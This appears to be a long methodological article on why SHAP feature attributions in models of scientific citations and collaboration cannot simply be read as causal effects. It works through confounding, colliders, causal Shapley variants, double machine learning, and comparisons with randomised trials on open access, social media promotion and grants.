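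Sharing a laboratory confounds the relationship between having shared co-authors and later publishing together, because it affects both. Suppose 10% of pairs share a laboratory. Of these, 80% have shared co-authors and 40% go on to publish together. Of the remaining pairs, 10% have shared co-authors and 2% go on to publish together. Suppose also that within each group, having shared co-authors makes no difference to whether a pair publishes together.

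Across all pairs, 20% of those with shared co-authors publish together, compared with 3% of those without. A well-trained model without laboratory data will predict exactly these rates. For a pair with shared co-authors, the SHAP value of that feature is +14 percentage points, even though shared co-authors have no causal effect and the model and the calculation are both correct.

Mediation occurs when one factor affects the outcome through another. In the graph, publishing more brings more shared co-authors, which may lead to a joint paper. When a model contains both features, the credit for publications leaves out much of this indirect effect. In the cancer-research study, high publication counts mostly lowered the predicted chance of a new link. That could be true among pairs with the same number of shared co-authors even if publishing more helps people find partners overall.

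Total and direct effects can have opposite signs in real data too. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, examined house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Prices were higher far from the main centres of employment, but a random forest predicted higher prices close to them when all other attributes were held fixed. They suggest that areas near these centres have drawbacks, such as crime, and that buyers would pay more to live there if it weren't for those drawbacks.

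Whether to hold a factor constant depends on the question. Researchers should hold topic similarity constant when estimating the effect of shared co-authors, because it is a confounder, but not when estimating the total effect of sharing a laboratory, because part of that effect comes through topic similarity. A single model with a fixed list of inputs cannot be right for both, so a single SHAP chart cannot show the total causal effects of all the model's features.

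Reverse causation is a simpler problem. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who predicts hours of study from grades. The predictions may be good, but giving a student extra points will not change how long the student studied. Collaboration studies reduce this risk by measuring features in an earlier period than the outcome. Some risk remains because two people may work together for years before their first joint paper and gain shared co-authors from side projects in the meantime. The 2021 impact factors in the breakthrough study are a clearer case, because some of the older papers may have helped make their journals prominent.

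### Keeping only active authors and connected pairs

The choice of cases can create an association where no causal effect exists if two factors both affect whether a case enters the data. Such a shared effect is called a collider. *Utilising structural causal models to improve the study of science* (2024) gives an example in which publication is the collider. In published work alone, open data appears to make research less reproducible, although its effect in the example is positive. Controlling for research rigour recovers the correct sign.

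The cancer-research study kept only authors who published in both the input and outcome periods. Any pair who wrote another joint paper met this condition, but a pair who stopped working together met it only if both published with other people. This selection could make seniority look harmful to lasting collaborations.

Suppose a study starts with 100 junior pairs and 100 senior pairs that have published together, and 30 pairs in each group continue to collaborate. The study excludes pairs in which someone leaves the field, which removes half of the 70 junior pairs that stop but only a tenth of the 70 senior pairs that stop. Among the remaining pairs, 30 of 65 junior pairs continue (46%), compared with 30 of 93 senior pairs (32%). Seniority has no effect on whether pairs continue, but a model trained on the remaining pairs would predict a lower chance for senior pairs.

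Selection might therefore explain part of the link that Mosallaie and colleagues found between long careers and discontinued collaborations. Counting the pairs dropped at each level of seniority would show how large the bias could be.

The analysis of persistent links also kept only pairs who had already published together. Suppose that topic similarity and a shared laboratory are independent, that each applies to half of all pairs, and that a pair publishes together if at least one applies. Among pairs who have published together, all those with dissimilar topics share a laboratory, but only half of those with similar topics do. If collaborations continue only when the pair shares a laboratory, and always do then, topic similarity appears to make persistence less likely, even though it has no effect. In the study, topic similarity raised the predicted chance of a persistent link, so selection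 did not reverse the sign, but it may have weakened the association.

### Similarity or influence?

Network studies have a further problem, because connected people tend to be similar before they influence each other. Suppose researchers whose co-authors win grants are more likely to win grants themselves. They may have learned from their co-authors, or ambitious people may choose to work together. SHAP would attribute part of the model's prediction to the co-authors' grants in either case.

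Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that observational data generally cannot separate these explanations when the similarity is unmeasured. Let $X_i$ be researcher $i$'s ambition, $A_{ij}$ the tie between researchers $i$ and $j$, and $Y_i(t)$ whether $i$ wins a grant in year $t$. Even without any influence, this path connects the two grants:

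$$Y_j(t-1)\leftarrow X_j\rightarrow A_{ij}\leftarrow X_i\rightarrow Y_i(t).$$

The tie is a collider, so among connected researchers, $j$'s earlier grant is evidence that $j$ is ambitious, which is evidence that $i$ is too and is therefore more likely to win a grant. Controlling for $i$'s earlier grants does not close this path, and neither does assuming all relationships are linear. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users on 46 characteristics to examine how an online service spread. Even matching on that many characteristics does not solve the problem if an unmeasured trait affects both friendship and adoption.

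The same uncertainty affects the study of faculty hiring. Co-authors from top-ten departments could help a candidate through training and recommendations, or they could have picked the most promising students to work with.

Social influence can also make a personal trait look like a cause. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks in which people with a similar trait tended to form ties and copied one another's choices. The trait had no effect on the choices, but it became a strong predictor of them as the choices spread among similar people. In science, if a method spreads among close colleagues, their nationality or training could look like a reason for using it.

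Co-authors also share surroundings. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes shared surroundings from similarity and concludes that available network data are very unlikely to contain adequate controls for similarity. A partial check would be to compare a researcher's current co-authors with people who become co-authors only later. Future co-authors should be about as similar to the researcher but have had less chance to influence them. If future co-authors' earlier grants predict the researcher's grants as well as current co-authors' grants do, influence is probably not the main explanation.

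### Putting a causal graph into Shapley values

Some versions of Shapley values use causal assumptions to divide credit among features. Suppose a model uses only publication count, and one researcher's prediction is one unit above average. Seniority almost determines publication count, so this simplified example assumes that the count can be inferred from seniority alone.

In all the methods, the value function $v$ rises from 0 to 1 when publications become known and stays at 1 when both features are known. The methods differ in the value of $v$ when only seniority is known. Marginal SHAP fills in publications from the whole population, so $v$ stays at 0 and seniority gets no credit.

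*Causal Shapley Values* defines $v(S)$ as the average prediction after someone sets the features in $S$ in the real world. In SHAP software, "interventional" instead means setting the model's inputs. If seniority affects publications, setting seniority raises the expected publication count, and $v(\{\text{seniority}\})$ becomes 1. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole unit, so averaging over the two orders gives 0.5 to each.

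Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry axiom and weight some feature orderings more than others. In their version for root causes, a known cause always comes before its effects, so seniority comes first and gets the full unit.

The table shows how the credit, written as (seniority, publications), changes with the causal graph. The asymmetric column uses the conditional value function, as Frye and colleagues do.

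| Why seniority and publications are linked | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority affects publications | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| A hidden common cause affects both | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Publications affect seniority, as in promotions | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

If seniority and publication count are correlated only because of a hidden common cause, changing someone's seniority would not change their publication count, so seniority gets no causal credit. A common cause provides no basis for putting either feature first, so the asymmetric method averages both orders and still gives seniority half the credit.

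*Causal Shapley Values* includes an example with an XGBoost model of bicycle rentals in Washington. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, both at about 13 °C. Marginal values attributed the two predictions to temperature in nearly the same way. Causal values also gave weight to the season, since 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the weight to the season.

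The asymmetric version can help find inequalities that work through other features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000. Sex had a small symmetric value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicted features such as occupation and working hours. However, the method is sensitive to the assumed order even when one feature has no influence on the other. If a model predicts 1 only when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is true, each feature has a symmetric value of 0.25 for a prediction of 1. Placing one feature before the other gives the first a value of 0 and the second a value of 0.5.

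These methods need a causal graph, or at least a partial order of the features, and the data alone cannot determine it. All three rows of the table are compatible with the same correlation between seniority and publications. Some arrows are easy to defend. For example, publishing more cannot change the year a career began. But topic similarity and shared co-authors probably affect each other, and laboratory membership, which is unmeasured, affects both.

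Even with the right causal graph, causal Shapley values divide the model's prediction among its features. In the laboratory example, shared co-authors are the model's only input, so every method gives them all the credit, although they have no effect on the outcome. *Causal Shapley Values* describes these values as estimates of a feature's total effect on the target. That holds only if the model also correctly predicts what would happen if someone changed its features in the world.

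### When a causal reading could hold

The best argument for reading a model causally comes from a formula. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when one feature, or a set of features $S$, takes a chosen value and the others keep their usual distribution. Zhao and Hastie point out that this is the same calculation as Pearl's back-door adjustment for causal effects,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\int \mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_S,x_C]\,dP(x_C),$$

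where $Y$ is the real outcome and $C$ contains all the other features. If the model estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_S,x_C]$ well, its partial dependence is the causal effect, provided that two conditions hold. No feature in $C$ may be an effect of a feature in $S$. And $C$ must block every back-door path, meaning every path into $S$ that could produce an association with $Y$, such as one through a common cause.

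Partial dependence also equals the marginal value function $v_{\text{marg}}(S)$, so marginal SHAP values would divide real expected outcomes if the two conditions held for every set $S$ in the Shapley formula. Because each feature appears in $S$ for some terms and in $C$ for others, this requires that no feature affects any other and that no confounding remains between the features and the outcome.

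The conditions are easier to meet for a single factor. Zhao and Hastie use 39,797 articles from the news site *Mashable* as an example. Editors usually settle the title late, so the other features are unlikely to be effects of it. Articles with strongly positive or negative titles had up to 30% more shares, but the partial dependence plot suggested a causal effect of no more than 10%. Even the 10% is uncertain, because a dramatic event could produce both a strong title and many shares. Zhao and Hastie say that such plots should be used to suggest causal hypotheses, not to replace experiments or careful observational studies.

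Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, look for causal information in the terms of the Shapley sum. They assume that a causal graph over the measured variables, with no hidden common causes, fully explains which variables are independent. They also measure $v(S)$ by how well the features in $S$ predict the outcome, instead of by a single prediction. Under these assumptions, a feature improves the prediction in every term of the sum if and only if it is a direct cause or direct effect of the outcome.

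This connects Shapley values to causes, but adding up the terms loses the connection. Ma and Tourani give an example with three causes, $A$, $B$ and $C$. The outcome $T$ is their sum plus noise, and another variable $S$ is their sum plus separate noise. The causes and noise terms are all independent and have the same variance. When $v$ is the share of variance explained, each true cause gets a Shapley value of 0.165. $S$ gets 0.255, although changing it would have no effect on $T$.

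Ha's citation ranking could therefore mislead even if the model had included measures of paper quality. If originality, rigour and clear writing all raise a paper's citations, and editors at leading journals look for the same qualities, the journal's prestige could rank above each of them, as $S$ does in the example.

Ma and Tourani also state a theorem that one feature should get a higher Shapley value than another if it contains all the information the other has about the outcome and the reverse is not true. Their proof needs this condition to hold whatever other features the model is given, which is more than the theorem assumes. The condition can fail when the second feature and the outcome both affect a third feature. They conclude that Shapley values do not generally reflect causal relationships.

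Causal estimates also depend on assumptions. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) lists the ones its own method needs to estimate the effects of inputs on a model's output. Bibliometric data usually violate several of these assumptions when the goal is to estimate effects on real outcomes. The table adds Zhao and Hastie's condition about effects among features, as it applies to SHAP.

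| Requirement | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| No unmeasured confounders | Databases seldom record laboratories, friendships or the quality of an idea |
| No feature affects another | Career age affects publications, which affect the h-index |
| Each value can occur with any values of the other features | No pair has a positive Adamic-Adar score without shared co-authors |
| A change has one clear meaning | An h-index can rise through new papers, self-citation or the passage of time |
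| Changing one case leaves the others alone | A new co-authorship changes the scores of other pairs, and one person's award may be another's loss |

A larger dataset would not fix these failures, because some depend on which variables researchers measure and others on how they define the change they are studying.

### Estimating one effect with double machine learning

Double machine learning starts from a causal question about one factor, then uses predictive models to adjust for the confounders. The original article, *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), uses one equation for the outcome and another for the factor of interest. In a simple version,

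$$Y=\theta D+g(X)+\varepsilon,\qquad D=m(X)+u.$$

Here $D$ is the factor whose effect $\theta$ researchers want to know, and $X$ contains the confounders. The functions $g$ and $m$ can be complicated. The noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $u$ average to zero for any given $X$.

The estimation has four steps:

1. Split the data into parts. For each part, train the helper models in the next two steps on the other parts.
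2. Predict the outcome $Y$ from $X$ alone, and subtract the prediction from the actual outcome.
3. Predict the factor $D$ from $X$ alone, and subtract the prediction from its actual value.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts what is left of $Y$ from what is left of $D$. Its slope is the estimate of $\theta$.

The helper models can be random forests or boosted trees. They need not be perfect, because the method uses a property called Neyman orthogonality, which makes the estimate insensitive to small errors in them. Let $a$ and $b$ be the errors in predicting $D$ and $Y$ from $X$. In a large sample, the estimate is approximately

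$$\frac{\theta\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]+\mathbb{E}[ab]}{\mathbb{E}[u^2]+\mathbb{E}[a^2]}.$$

The errors enter the formula only squared or multiplied by each other. If $\mathbb{E}[u^2]=1$ and both errors are 0.1, a true effect of 0.50 becomes about 0.505. Splitting the data, known as cross-fitting, matters because a helper model trained on a case may have fitted that case's noise. The errors would then be related to $u$ and $\varepsilon$, and the formula would no longer hold. Simulations in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) show that estimators without orthogonality can have substantial bias and misleading confidence intervals.

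In the laboratory example, let $D$ be 1 if a pair has shared co-authors and 0 otherwise. If $X$ records whether the pair shares a laboratory, the helper models predict a 40% chance of a joint paper for laboratory pairs and 2% for the others. Within each group, pairs with and without shared co-authors publish together equally often. The part of $Y$ that the helper models don't predict is therefore unrelated to the part of $D$ they don't predict, and the estimated effect is correctly zero.

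Researchers still have to use a causal graph to choose $X$, which should include topic similarity but not other versions of the shared-co-author score. If $D$ is the number of common neighbours and $X$ contains the Adamic-Adar index, the helper model can predict $D$ almost perfectly, leaving hardly any variation from which to estimate an effect. SHAP would still produce a value for each score, whereas double machine learning would produce a very wide confidence interval. The interval is more useful because it shows the lack of evidence.

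The method estimates the effect of one chosen factor, so replacing a chart of 18 features would require a separate run for each, with its own graph and list of confounders. It cannot correct for a confounder that nobody measured. Without laboratory data, it would estimate that shared co-authors raise the chance of a joint paper by 17 percentage points, and a large sample would give that wrong estimate a narrow confidence interval. Author affiliations could help, but papers often name only a university or department, so part of the false effect would probably remain.

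## Attributions compared with known causal effects

In a simulation, researchers set the true causal effects themselves, so they can check directly whether SHAP values match them. For real citations and careers, the true effects are unknown. But for a few factors that predict citations, such as the journal, open access and earlier grants, randomised trials or other causal studies provide estimates to compare with the SHAP values.

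### A simulated subscription business

SHAP's article on causal claims, written with researchers at Microsoft, simulates 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. An XGBoost model predicts renewal from eight features. The features exclude how much each customer needs the product and how many bugs they encounter, both of which affect renewal. The article supplies no background data, so its SHAP values are path-dependent.

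| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Small and positive | Negative |
| Advertising spending | None | Positive |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, but too small |
| State of the economy | Positive | About right |

The first three features, whose effects the model gets wrong, also had the highest global importances, so a manager who used the importance chart to decide what to change would start with them.

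Discounts get the wrong sign because the simulated sales team offers larger ones to customers who need the product less. In the code, a customer with a need score of −1 gets an average discount of 31%, and one with a score of 1 gets 19%. The second customer's greater need directly raises the log-odds of renewal by about 2.5, while the smaller discount lowers them by only 0.04. Bug reports have a similar problem, since people who need the product use it more and report more of the bugs they find.

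The attribution for advertising is misleading even though the model has all the relevant information. The company spends more on advertising to heavy users and to customers whose product had a recent upgrade, and both groups renew more often. Advertising spend therefore summarises two real causes of renewal, and XGBoost, which tends to build simple models, uses that one column in place of both. An h-index could similarly stand in for the real causes of citations in a citation model.

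The model underestimates the effect of sales calls because it attributes part of that effect to a near-duplicate feature, the number of interactions with the customer. In the simulation's equations, one more call raises the log-odds of renewal by about 0.27, but only 0.035 of that is direct. Most of the rest comes from the call increasing interactions and the customer's need for the product. A model trained on sales calls alone came closer to the true effect, as expected given that the code assigns calls at random.

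The economy feature is independent of everything else in the simulation, measured or hidden, so the model had nothing to confuse it with.

The article then applied double machine learning, which adjusts for other features before estimating one effect. For advertising, where the earlier error came from measured features, the method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). It still wrongly estimated a large negative effect for discounts after adjusting for all seven other observed features, because need was unmeasured.

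According to the article, researchers who are unsure whether to control for a feature are generally safer controlling for it. Following that advice is riskier with network data, where a control may be a collider or a consequence of the factor under study.

A real cause can also receive an attribution of zero, as seniority did under marginal SHAP in the last section's example. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) simulates salaries with three inputs, one of which affects the outcome only through the others. Marginal SHAP gives that input a value of zero in every case.

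### Testing explanations on many datasets

The subscription example was built to show what can go wrong, so it provides little evidence of how often things do. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, began a broader test by reviewing 150 business papers that had used SHAP or LIME, an older method that fits a simple model around a single case. In 63 of them (42%), the researchers drew conclusions about the world from explanations of a model, and another 15% used ambiguous language.

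For their main test, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and a linear approval rule. They trained a neural network on the data (accuracy 0.86, AUC 0.93) and used SHAP to explain its predictions for 100 applicants. They then checked whether each SHAP value had the same sign as the feature's true effect, whether the SHAP ranking of features agreed with the ranking by true effect, and whether SHAP identified the most important features. SHAP did no better than random numbers on signs and rankings.

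They repeated the test on 100 simulated datasets with independent features, linear rules and no noise. When a dataset had more than 20 features, the SHAP values had the right sign less than half the time.

These results sound worse than they are. A SHAP value is not a slope, so even a perfect explanation of a linear model would get the sign right only about half the time. The same is true in the similar test by Bilodeau and colleagues.

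Ragodos and colleagues recognise this and propose dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average, which turns it back into a slope if the model is linear. In the loan data, this raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from about 0 to about 0.6. The errors that remained are more informative:

- When married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner, SHAP almost never found the correct sign for marriage.
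- When the researchers made all the features independent, the rankings agreed much better with the true effects.
- Explanations improved with the accuracy of the model, but they still contained wrong signs at an AUC of 0.99.
- Averaging explanations over ten neural networks brought no significant improvement for SHAP.

Some of the difficulty comes from the simulation. Its credit score is an exact linear combination of four other features: credit history, inquiries, missed payments and the share of available credit in use. The score can never change while the other four stay the same, so no method could estimate its separate effect from these data alone. Ragodos and colleagues also count the total effect as the correct answer for a feature that influences others, such as credit inquiries, although the model can assign part of that effect to the credit score.

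The main tests used neural networks, so their detailed results may not apply to tree ensembles. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) includes a random forest and makes a fairer comparison. For a simulated feature with a slope of 10 and a mean of 0.5, it compares the SHAP values with $10(x-0.5)$ instead of with 10. The forest recovered a nonlinear effect better than the study's own method, but it also found effects for pure-noise features. In a real dataset, where the true effects are unknown, a researcher could not tell these two results apart.

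### Journals

Ha's model ranked the journal or conference first among 14 factors that predict citations. In *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations*, Traag (2021) asked why papers in high-impact journals get more citations. The journals may select papers that would be highly cited anywhere, or publication there may itself attract citations.

Traag used preprints to separate a journal's effect on citations from a paper's ability to attract them on its own. The citations that a preprint gets before publication cannot depend on where it will later appear, so they indicate that ability. Of 1,341,016 preprints on arXiv, a repository used mostly by physicists and mathematicians, 727,186 had a link to a published version, and Traag found 664,741 of these in Scopus. The analysis covered journals with at least 20 papers that had been on arXiv for at least 30 days before publication,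 and treated each field and year separately.

In the model, each paper $i$ has a latent citation rate $\phi_i$, which reflects its tendency to attract citations wherever it appears. Each journal $J$ has a multiplier $\theta_J$, which applies only after publication. The expected number of new citations on day $t$ is

$$\lambda_i(t)\,f_i(t)\,\bigl(m+C_i(t-1)\bigr),\qquad \lambda_i(t)=\begin{cases}\phi_i & \text{before publication}\\ \phi_i\theta_J & \text{after publication.}\end{cases}$$

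Here $C_i(t-1)$ is the number of citations so far, so papers with many citations attract more. The function $f_i(t)$ makes interest fade with age, and the constant $m=30$ allows a paper with no citations to get its first. For a paper published soon after its preprint, the expected number of citations in the long run is about $30(e^{\phi_i\theta_J}-1)$.

For condensed-matter papers published in 2016, the 95% interval for the multiplier was 6.0 to 9.9 for *Nature* and 7.5 to 12.0 for *Science*. Because citations bring further citations, the effect on the total is larger than the multiplier. Traag calculates that a paper with 200 citations in *Nature* would have had almost 350 in *Science* and fewer than ten if it had stayed on arXiv. These figures are rough, since the formula gives between 7 and 12 citations for the arXiv-only paper across the interval for *Nature*.

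The multiplier compares appearing in a journal with appearing in none. An author choosing between two journals needs the ratio of their multipliers, which for *Nature* and *Science* is much closer to 1.

Traag found evidence of both a causal effect and selection. Journals with higher impact tended to have higher multipliers (average correlation 0.45, both on a log scale) and to publish papers with higher latent rates (average correlation 0.54). In condensed matter, for example, the typical latent rate was 0.15–0.17 in *Physical Review Letters* but only 0.013–0.027 in the lower-impact *Europhysics Letters*.

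A journal's SHAP value in a citation model mixes the effect of the journal with the quality of the papers it selects. Ha's advice to choose the right journal has some basis, but the SHAP ranking cannot show how much an author would gain by following it. Traag's correlations cannot show this either, because they measure how closely each of these two parts follows journal impact, not how large it is.

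The estimates also depend heavily on the model. Traag found 15.9 million citations after publication but only 156,528 before it, about one for every four papers matched in Scopus. Citations after publication mainly provide information about the product $\phi_i\theta_J$, so separating the paper's contribution from the journal's depends on these few early citations and on the model's assumptions. The correlation with journal impact was 0.72 for selection and 0.063 for the multiplier in high-energy physics in 2002, but 0.050 and 0.79, respectively, in astrophysics in 2012. The fields may have differed this much, but the pattern could also arise because the two quantities are hard to estimate separately, much as SHAP credit can shift between near-duplicate features.

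Traag points out other limits. The model gives every paper in a journal the same multiplier, although unknown authors may gain more from a famous journal than well-known ones. It does not count citations from other preprints, which probably makes the multipliers too high. It would also attribute to the journal any improvement due to peer review, although Traag thinks such improvements rarely change citation rates much. The data come mostly from physics and mathematics, whereas Ha's 33 million publications were not limited to those fields.

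Traag's causal diagram also includes a possible case of mediation. If sound methods increase a paper's citations only by getting it into a better journal, the SHAP values for methods can be zero in a model that includes the journal.

### Open access

Before any trials, many studies had found that freely available papers got more citations, often 200% to 700% more. A model trained on such data would probably give open access a large positive attribution. But authors might be more likely to make their best papers free, and successful authors might be more likely to choose open access.

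In *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008) removed this choice by randomly assigning 247 articles in 11 physiology journals to be free on publication and leaving 1,372 others behind the subscription barrier. In the first six months, the free articles had 89% more full-text downloads, 42% more PDF downloads and 23% more visitors. But after 9 to 12 months, 59% of the free articles had been cited, compared with 63% of the subscription articles.

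After adjusting for other differences, Davis and colleagues estimated that open access changed citations by −5%, with a 95% interval from −19% to +10%. This interval rules out effects close to the earlier figures, at least for these journals and this period.

In the same regression, review articles had 34% more citations than other articles, and articles with an author in the United States had 17% more. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference for open access was not. Open access was the only one of the three factors assigned at random, so only its estimate has a straightforward causal interpretation.

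On the day the trial appeared, the open-access advocate Stevan Harnad objected in *Davis et al's 1-year Study of Self-Selection Bias* (Harnad, 2008) that it had no control group of articles that authors had chosen to make free, and therefore allowed, in the words of the title, "No Conclusion". The objection has some merit. To show that authors' choices explain the usual advantage, a study should find the advantage among self-selected articles in the same journals and then find that it disappears under random assignment. Davis and colleagues found only 20 articles that authors had posted online themselves, too few for a useful comparison. Harnad later pointed to a 2010 study, which he co-authored, that reported an advantage even where institutions required open access.

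A longer and larger trial, *Open access, readership, citations*, addressed the complaint about time but not the one about the missing control group. It covered 36 journals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities, with 712 free articles and 2,533 controls. The free articles again had more downloads but no more citations within three years. Davis told Physics World that if there is an effect, it is "much smaller than previously reported".

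Davis and colleagues suggest that the extra readers were mostly people who do not write papers, since active researchers usually have subscriptions through their institutions. The result might differ in a field or country where many researchers lack access. Every article in the physiology journals became free after a year, so the first trial tested early access rather than permanent access.

### Promotion on social media

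Papers shared on social media tend to get more citations. *The Patterns and Impact of Social Media Exposure of Journal Publications* examines 1,666 gastroenterology articles, 477 of which the journals had tweeted. The tweeted articles averaged 36.9 citations and the others 27.4. Adjusting for possible confounders increased the gap to about 13 citations. But the journals chose which articles to tweet and may have picked the ones they expected to do well.

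In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024), eleven scientists who averaged about 15,000 followers tweeted 110 randomly chosen papers over 16 months. Each paper had four controls from the same journal and month. In the five journals that supplied data, downloads on the day of the tweet were 3.9 times as high as for the controls. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in Web of Science and 12% more in Google Scholar, but neither difference was statistically significant.

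*Does social media promotion influence citation counts* (Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues, 2025) followed 177 neurosurgery papers for 4.5 years. The journal had promoted about half of them with a single tweet. The promoted papers averaged 12.8 citations and the others 16.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The table adds three earlier trials that Branch and colleagues summarise.

| Trial | Articles | Promotion | Difference in citations |
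|---|---|---|---|
| Public health journal | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | +13% (p = 0.70) |
| European cardiology journals | 694 | Twitter, with a day of free access | +12% (p = 0.17 in a reanalysis) |
| *Cephalalgia* | 48 | Press releases, graphics and many platforms | +11% to +19% (p = 0.18 to 0.04) |
| Branch and colleagues | 550 | One tweet by a scientist | +7% to +12% (p > 0.15) |
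| Schmidt and colleagues | 177 | One tweet by the journal | −23% (p = 0.17) |

The cardiology trial originally reported a highly significant gain, using a statistical model that assumed citation counts vary much less than they do. The reanalysis accounted for the extra variation.

Four of the five estimates are between +7% and +19%, and the trials are too small to detect a gain of around 10%, so they do not rule out an effect of promotion. Given the spread of citations in the neurosurgery trial, a simple comparison of averages would need roughly 2,300 articles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Most of the estimates are still well below the 35% gap among the gastroenterology articles.

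A trial in thoracic surgery reported a far larger benefit. Thirteen accounts with a combined 52,983 followers tweeted four articles a day, and a year later the tweeted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the controls. Philip Davis, who had led the open-access trials, criticised the study in The Scholarly Kitchen (2020), a blog about academic publishing. He rebuilt the dataset from a published list of the articles and found no difference between the groups. The trial team replied that the reanalysis rested on a false premise, and Davis insisted that readers had a right to see the evidence. The dispute remains unresolved, and the trial's result deserves little weight because an outsider could not reproduce it.

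The clearest gain came from TrendMD, a service that promotes articles across publishers' sites. *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform* reports a trial in which the 1,600 promoted articles averaged 48.1 citations after three years, compared with 37.5 for the controls, a gain of 28% (95% interval for the difference: 3.8 to 17.3 citations). TrendMD may reach people already reading research, whereas a tweet also reaches many who will never write a paper. If a feature called "online attention" combined both kinds of exposure, its SHAP value would not show which kind brings citations.

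### Grants, star collaborators and friends

Authors' past success also receives credit in citation models and in Sheng and colleagues' model of breakthroughs. Nobody can assign reputations at random, but funding cut-offs come close to random assignment. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off have almost the same review scores, so luck largely decides which of them get the grant.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants who narrowly won early-career grants in the Netherlands with those who narrowly missed out. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding. The researchers found no evidence that better work explained the winners' later success. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for funding less often.

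Winning a grant may not raise the impact of a scientist's papers. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared narrow winners and near misses among junior applicants to the US National Institutes of Health. A near miss increased a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the agency's grant system by more than 10%. But the near-miss applicants who stayed went on to publish papers with more impact than the narrow winners' papers, and the departure of weaker scientists did not seem to explain all of the difference.

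An earlier grant could therefore have a positive causal effect on future funding and a negative one on citations. Both studies apply only to applicants near the cut-off, who may differ from the prize-winners and highly cited authors in many bibliometric datasets.

The best-known natural experiment on network position uses unexpected deaths. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. A well-known co-author therefore seems to make a fairly modest difference. The study measures the loss from losing an existing co-author, which may not equal the gain from a new one. It also cannot show whether co-authors from top departments help young computer scientists get jobs, the question that the faculty-hiring data left open.

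Outside science, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) tried to separate influence from similarity in a messaging network of 27.4 million people. Their paper, *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, is the matched study of an online service that Shalizi and Thomas discuss. Users were more likely to adopt the service if their friends had. The researchers compared users who had adopter friends with similar users who did not. Similarity explained more than half of the apparent influence, and simpler methods had overestimated influence by 300% to 700%.

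If unmeasured traits also made friends alike, as Shalizi and Thomas suspect, the true influence could be even smaller. Adopting a free service is different from choosing a co-author, so these percentages do not apply to science. But a SHAP value for "friends who adopted" would have combined the effects of similarity and influence.

### SHAP and causal estimates on the same data

All of these comparisons pair an attribution from one dataset with a causal estimate from another. A better test would compute both for the same papers or researchers. No study published by December 2026 appears to have done this with bibliometric data.

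The closest study is about a different kind of citation. In *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models*, Moore and Dunne (2026) examined which web pages AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude cite in their answers. Moore and Dunne work for Discovered Labs, which tracks such citations for software businesses. They collected about two million citations and measured more than 60 features of 10,042 cited pages.

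Two features had far higher SHAP values than the rest in a boosted-tree model: the authority of the website, with a global importance of 0.381, and the overlap between the words on a page and the words in the company's test questions. No other page feature scored above 0.060. Word overlap also had a clear effect in the double machine learning analysis. An increase of one standard deviation raised citations by 0.35 on a base-2 log scale, or about 27%.

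This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both methods used the same observational data, so an unmeasured confounder could bias the results of both. Analysts at the company wrote the questions, and pages on subjects they frequently asked about had more chances to be cited. The overlap may partly reflect which questions they chose. The sample also left out pages with fewer than two citations, so it cannot show what gets a page cited in the first place.

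Website authority has no causal estimate to compare with its SHAP value. Moore and Dunne defined it as the average number of citations (on a log scale) of a website's pages, with an adjustment for small samples. Because it is built from the outcome, it will rank high whenever websites differ in citations, whatever the reason.

The results for page speed show more clearly how an association can be misleading. Across all websites, faster pages had fewer citations, but within the same website the association shrank towards zero or changed sign. Large brands had slower pages and more citations, so the effect of brand looked like an effect of speed in the comparison across websites.

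Existing bibliometric data would allow a more direct test. In the open-access trials, articles were randomly assigned to be free, so open access was independent of the other features, like the economy in the subscription example. If researchers trained a tree ensemble on those articles, the gap between the average SHAP values for open access in free and subscription articles should be close to the causal effect. They could then train the same kind of model on articles whose authors chose open access. If the journals and years were comparable, the difference between the two gaps would show how much of the second gap came from confounding.

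Journals are harder to study this way because editors are unlikely to accept papers at random. But Traag has published the data and code behind the multipliers. Researchers could train a citation model on the same preprints and check whether the journals with the highest SHAP values also have the highest multipliers, or only select the most citable papers.
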